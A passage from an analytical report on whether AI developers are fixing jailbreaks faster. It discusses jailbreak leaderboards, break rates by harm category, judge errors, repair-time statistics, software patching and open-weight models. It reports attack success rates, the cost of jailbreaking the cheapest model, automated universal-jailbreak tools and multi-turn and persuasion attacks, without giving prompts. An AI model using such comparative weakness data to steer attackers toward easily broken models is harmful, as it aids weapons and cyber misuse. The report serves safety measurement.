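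FAR.AI probably undercounted jailbreaks, because its automated judge missed 24 percent of the successful answers that people had identified. If it missed that share for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work about 98 percent of the time to reach the 75 percent cutoff for a universal jailbreak. In biology the judge missed about a third, so even a jailbreak that always worked would average only 67 percent. The misses must be uneven, because ten jailbreaks qualified for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, they weaken the finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology.

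*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try another. If any of the four models could give the help an attacker wants, the relevant figure is the cost of jailbreaking the cheapest one, which was $58 overall and $24 for cyberattacks. Fable 5's strong safeguards therefore mainly prevent misuse of abilities that the less protected models lack.

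### Break rates and safety scores

Gray Swan tests new models soon after release and publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. These are the results for three models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Date of report | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

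The reports on the two OpenAI models are from the same day, so comparing them can't show whether the company's safeguards are improving. All three models did slightly worse on biology, although developers have generally defended it most heavily. The two tests use different requests, and the biology requests may be harder to block. The rates count single answers, so a model could have a rate of 3 percent even if no universal jailbreak works on it.

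Break rates also depend on how long the attacker can keep talking to the model. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, single-message attacks succeeded 2.2 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7 percent of the time against GPT-5.4. Attacks that continued over a conversation succeeded 11 and 25 percent of the time, respectively.

Gray Swan's public competitions give some idea of how much attackers vary, which the British figures don't. In its November 2026 challenge, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success, but they averaged 133 successes each. They may have made more attempts than the others as well as being more skilled. Either way, a figure such as "seven hours" could be very different with another tester. Break rates also varied widely between models, from 0.3 percent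 for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own that uses common jailbreak techniques. The requests concern harms that nearly everyone condemns, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the abuse of children. The firm tests closed models through their developers' services, and open-weight models without classifiers because an attacker could run those models that way.

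The index also gives models credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the top score. Refusals of harmful requests count for more, but a model can still raise its score without becoming harder to break. Suppose refusals counted twice as much. A model that refused 95 percent of harmful requests and answered 70 percent of harmless ones would score 87. One that refused only 85 percent but answered 95 percent would score 88, though it gave harmful help three times as often. The index is useful for choosing a model for ordinary work, but the refusal rate under attack, taken by itself, is a better measure of how hard a model is to break.

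All these measures describe a model on the day of the test. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that scores on its test of biological safeguards change from day to day, apparently because developers keep adjusting the systems around their models. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that there is no agreed way to compare such safeguards, so a developer can choose the measure that makes its progress look best.

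SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 entered F5's security ranking in last place in August 2026, but a later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with a score of 93 out of 100. This improvement would fit Davies's view that resistance depends mostly on how much a company invests in it, though SpaceXAI could also have tuned the model to the kinds of attack that F5 uses. FAR.AI could help distinguish these explanations by testing Grok 4.7 with its 1,500 combinations and with new attacks that adapt to the model.

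## Whether defenders are getting faster

Defenders would be getting faster if the defender's lag, the time from a jailbreak's discovery to a tested fix, were shrinking. Nobody publishes that figure over time, so anyone who believes it is shrinking has to argue indirectly. The argument has four premises:

1. New jailbreaks cost more to find than they used to.
2. Fixes arrive sooner after a report.
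3. Fixes hold when attackers alter the method.
4. These gains reach most developers and most kinds of harm.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The lag includes the time between a finder discovering a jailbreak and the developer learning of it, and none of the premises covers that period. If jailbreaks became harder to find, each one would be worth more, and finders might keep them secret for longer. The conclusion also depends on finders reporting about as promptly as before.

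### Whether new jailbreaks cost more to find

To show that defenders are getting faster, equally skilled testers would have to attack each new model under the same protocol, run several separate searches per model, and count the failed ones. Anthropic's tests of four successive classifier systems come closest, but the company changed the questions and rewards partway through. The British rise in search time from 10 minutes to 7 hours compares only two models.

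*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested the same published attacks on models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the newer models resisted much better. Against the best two, OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attacks succeeded about 17 percent of the time on average. Newer models might score well just because their training data included the public test questions. After two more experiments to check for this, the paper still calls the improvement a "qualitative leap". The most advanced attacks, which spread a request over several messages or combine techniques, still succeeded more than half the time.

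Attackers' tools have also improved. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak matter much less once a program does the searching. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, though the model resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations.

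The speed of the cycle depends on how long a search takes with the tools attackers have now, and nobody has published repeated measurements of that. The British testers also improved over time, as Davies noted, so the hours probably understate developers' progress. A defender of the premise could add that few people can build such a tool, and that account monitoring should detect a program sending thousands of prompts more easily than a person sending fifty.

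### Whether fixes arrive sooner

Measuring whether defenders are getting faster requires the report date and the date of any tested fix for every report a developer receives over several years, including reports that never lead to a fix. No developer publishes such a record for jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute attributes some of the recent progress to companies' increased efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them rapidly, but it gives no repair times. The three prompt injection cases with a median of 11 days are too few to show a trend.

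The best argument that fixes are getting faster is that developers have better tools. OpenAI's 2023 safeguard against the DAN prompts came with a new version of the model, while in June 2026 Anthropic trained a separate classifier in less than three weeks.

The two cases are hard to compare because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long its repair took, and Anthropic was working while its best public model was offline. Together they make it likely that developers can now fix some jailbreaks faster, but they don't show how long developers take to fix a jailbreak after an ordinary report.

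Some reported jailbreaks may still go unfixed for a long time. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, describes a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still works and that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about such problems. The researcher had published several ways around Anthropic's safeguards in July with collaborators from the institute that runs CERT/CC. This is only one side of the dispute, but if the claim is right, the method had gone about five months without a fix by December 5, and a median based only on completed fixes would leave it out.

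### Whether fixes hold against variants

Researchers could test whether defenders are getting faster by trying to revive each blocked method at fixed intervals, perhaps 30 and 90 days after the fix, with the same number of attempts every year. No public series of such tests exists. Laboratory results are mixed. A classifier trained on one example of each attack blocked most prepared variants, but attackers who adapted to the defense they faced beat most of the 12 defenses tested.

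Those attackers had far more computing power than most people have, so a fix that fails in the laboratory might still hold for months in a real product. This reply is reasonable, but it means the fix holds because getting around it takes a lot of resources. The premise about variants then depends on the premise about the resources attackers need, so it doesn't separately support the conclusion.

A fix can also weaken when a developer upgrades the model, even if attackers find nothing new. The AI Security Institute warns that if the developer keeps the old classifier, the new model may be able to process a language or encoding that the classifier can't. The new model can also be easier to jailbreak, as Claude Fable 5.1 was with persuasive rewording. A record of fixes should therefore include the results of retesting each old jailbreak whenever the model changes.

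### Whether the gains reach most developers and harms

A test series suitable for tracking whether defenders are getting faster would repeat the same attacks on every major developer's models and report results separately for each kind of harm. The AI Security Institute has found much less progress outside biology and on some companies' systems. FAR.AI's leaderboard could become such a series if the group keeps its method fixed, but the leaderboard began only in 2026.

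Progress can be uneven even within one company. The table pools the two attacks that Franco ran on all three Anthropic models.

| Attack success rate, percent | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Fraud and other crime | 8.2 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| All ten categories | 5.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 |

The improvement in child safety lasted through both releases, and most of the improvement in cybersecurity did too. For fraud and other crime, the rate fell by four-fifths and then rose well above its starting point. The stronger attacker model used on Fable 5.1 could explain some of that rise, but it did not raise the rate for child safety.

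Many smaller companies aren't set up to receive reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent provided no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

If small companies lag behind, it may not matter much for harms that require the most capable models, since a few large companies make those. It does matter for other harms, because an attacker can get help with them from a weaker model.

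### How a false trend can appear

Reported repair times can improve for many reasons besides faster repairs. The simplest is that the data leave out slow cases. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 53 flaws in programs that connect language models to outside tools. Maintainers took 37 days on average to fix the flaws they had repaired, but the unfixed ones had already been open for an average of 92 days when data collection ended. An average based only on completed fixes would therefore greatly underestimate the wait.

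Missing cases also make recent fixes look faster than earlier ones. Suppose a developer publishes a list of completed fixes at the end of December. A jailbreak reported on October 1 can be on the list only if the fix took three months or less, while the fix for one reported in January could have taken nearly a year. Average repair times would seem to fall during the year even if developers were no faster. A fairer measure is the share of reports fixed within, say, 60 days, counting only reports that are at least 60 days old.

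Developers can also choose which dates they use to measure response time. If a company started measuring the time until its first change instead of the time until a tested fix, it could announce an improvement without working any faster. Outsiders usually couldn't check, because secrecy agreements cover many of the reports.

Replacing models can also make repairs look faster than they are. If a company retires every model after 90 days and drops the unfinished repairs from its records, it will never report a repair that took longer than 90 days. Replacing models more often would then lower the average reported repair time, even if engineers worked no faster.

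A change in the mix of reports can lower the median fix time even when the records are complete. If a developer always fixed minor jailbreaks in 5 days and serious ones in 60, the median would fall from 60 days to 5 when minor jailbreaks went from a minority of reports to a majority.

| Year | Minor reports | Serious reports | Median time to fix | Mean time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 60 days | 38 days |
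| 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 days | 29 days |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 5 days | 16 days |

The median falls from 60 days to 5 because minor reports become the majority, and the mean falls by more than half, but the serious jailbreaks take as long as before. This could easily happen in practice. Anthropic described all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30, 2026 as minor, and has since opened a reporting program to anyone, which may bring in many more minor reports.

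Separate figures for each severity level would solve most of this problem, and Anthropic's draft scale could provide the levels. But a jailbreak's rating on that scale falls as freely available models improve. A developer that re-rated old cases could move slowly fixed jailbreaks out of the serious group, so each case should keep the rating it had when it was first reported.

Measurements of how well models resist jailbreaks also depend on the testers' skill and time. The same safeguard looks weaker if testers have become more skilled over the past year, and stronger if they have less time. To separate these effects from changes in the safeguards, testers could attack an old model again whenever they test a new one. If the old model has become easier to break, the testers or their tools have probably improved.

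Changing the benchmark can also create an apparent improvement. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in an early version of the MLCommons benchmark, but by only 7.6 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating this as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed. For the three smallest models tested in version 1.0, the increase was about 21 points, close to the earlier result.

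The new judge's errors are also hard to correct for. On answers that people had labeled, it rated 16 percent of the unsafe ones safe and 38 percent of the safe ones unsafe. Those rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have rated at least 38 percent of all answers unsafe, and it rated only 19 percent unsafe even under attack. Its accuracy must depend on the kind of answer, so a new set of models or attacks could change the score even with the same judge.

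Even the number of judges who must agree that an attack succeeded can reverse a trend. Franco required four of five, and under that rule Fable 5.1 was easier to break than the older Opus 4.8. If one vote had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have been slightly easier to break, at 10.4 percent against 9.9 percent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the hardest to break under every rule.

Finally, a developer can make a model more resistant by blocking more harmless requests. Fable 5 answered 56 percent of Franco's prompts in the two attacks, while Fable 5.1 answered 76 percent. Anthropic has said that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Looser blocking might therefore explain some of Fable 5.1's higher jailbreak rate, but probably not most of it, because the rate rose far more for fraud than for cybersecurity, and Fable 5.1 was much more vulnerable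 to persuasion among the prompts that both models answered.

### How the cycle compares with software patching

Unlike jailbreaks, flaws in ordinary software have a long record of repair times. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that reports flaws to software companies and publishes the dates. The median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The program gives companies 120 days before it publishes, so the deadline may influence repair times more than the difficulty of the work does.

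Google's Chrome browser shows a modest improvement. The median for outside reports was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Reports that credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days. If their share is growing, that could explain some of the improvement, as in the invented example.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) looks at companies in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected partners access to its strongest model for finding flaws. Compared with other companies, they did not become more than about 13 percent slower at fixing flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and they may have become faster. But the data cover only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed. Lbath and colleagues found that only 5 to 26 percent of reports sent in bulk to outside maintainers had led to a fix, so the median repair time can stay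 stable while many flaws remain unfixed.

Software companies also have to get the fix to users, a step that providers of hosted models mostly avoid. In Xiao and colleagues' study of Firefox, the median wait from a public patch to its release was 19 days. That is fast for the industry, and Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Users then have to install the release. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of devices and forces a restart on day 11.

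A developer that updates the classifier on a hosted chatbot protects nearly everyone at once. Fixes for software installed on individual machines spread much more slowly. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which half had the fix after 27 days if updates were silent and after 41 days if people had to install them. In large organizations, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of machines.

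Hosted models therefore have an advantage, but a fix doesn't do the same thing to a model as it does to software. A programmer can often remove a software bug completely, for example by adding a missing password check. In a study that Lbath and colleagues cite, only about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes left part of the flaw in place.

A developer usually only makes a jailbreak work less often, so the time to fix one depends on the success rate the developer accepts. If one developer accepts 10 percent and another waits for 1 percent, the first may report faster fixes simply because it stops earlier. If the median fix took 20 days for jailbreaks and 100 days for software flaws, that wouldn't show that AI companies are five times as fast, because "fixed" means different things in the two cases. Anthropic says in a footnote to its announcement about Fable 5 that software flaws are generally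 easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

Software repairs are also more likely to last. A password check doesn't block legitimate users, so developers have no reason to remove it, but they may later loosen a classifier that blocks harmless requests.

### Models that cannot be recalled

A fix for an open-weight model reaches only people who choose to install it. The AI Security Institute notes that developers can't patch weaknesses in released weights, because they no longer host the model. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can add a classifier, but that doesn't protect other people's copies.

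A jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy of a model keeps working indefinitely, so its time to fix is infinite. Including these copies would make the average time to fix infinite too, while excluding them without saying so would make the industry look much faster than it is. Any record should list them separately, with the number of known methods that work on each released version.

The most useful protection has to come before release. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this effectively and selectively removed the targeted abilities from open-weight models that work with proteins. But the protection might not survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains the released model further on their own data. For these models, measuring how much training it takes to restore the ability is more informative than measuring repair time.

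Open-weight models also limit the value of fixing closed ones quickly. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Lbath and colleagues compare Mythos Preview with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that came out four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent.

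The AI Security Institute calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to repair software, prepare for attacks or strengthen the rules. A jailbreak of a closed model takes away part of that time, and a quick fix limits the loss. If the buffer is eight months and a serious jailbreak works for 40 days, attackers have access for about a sixth of it. If the developer later halves the repair time to 20 days, but open models catch up sooner and shorten the buffer to four months, attackers still have access for about a sixth of it, and defenders have half as much protected time as before.
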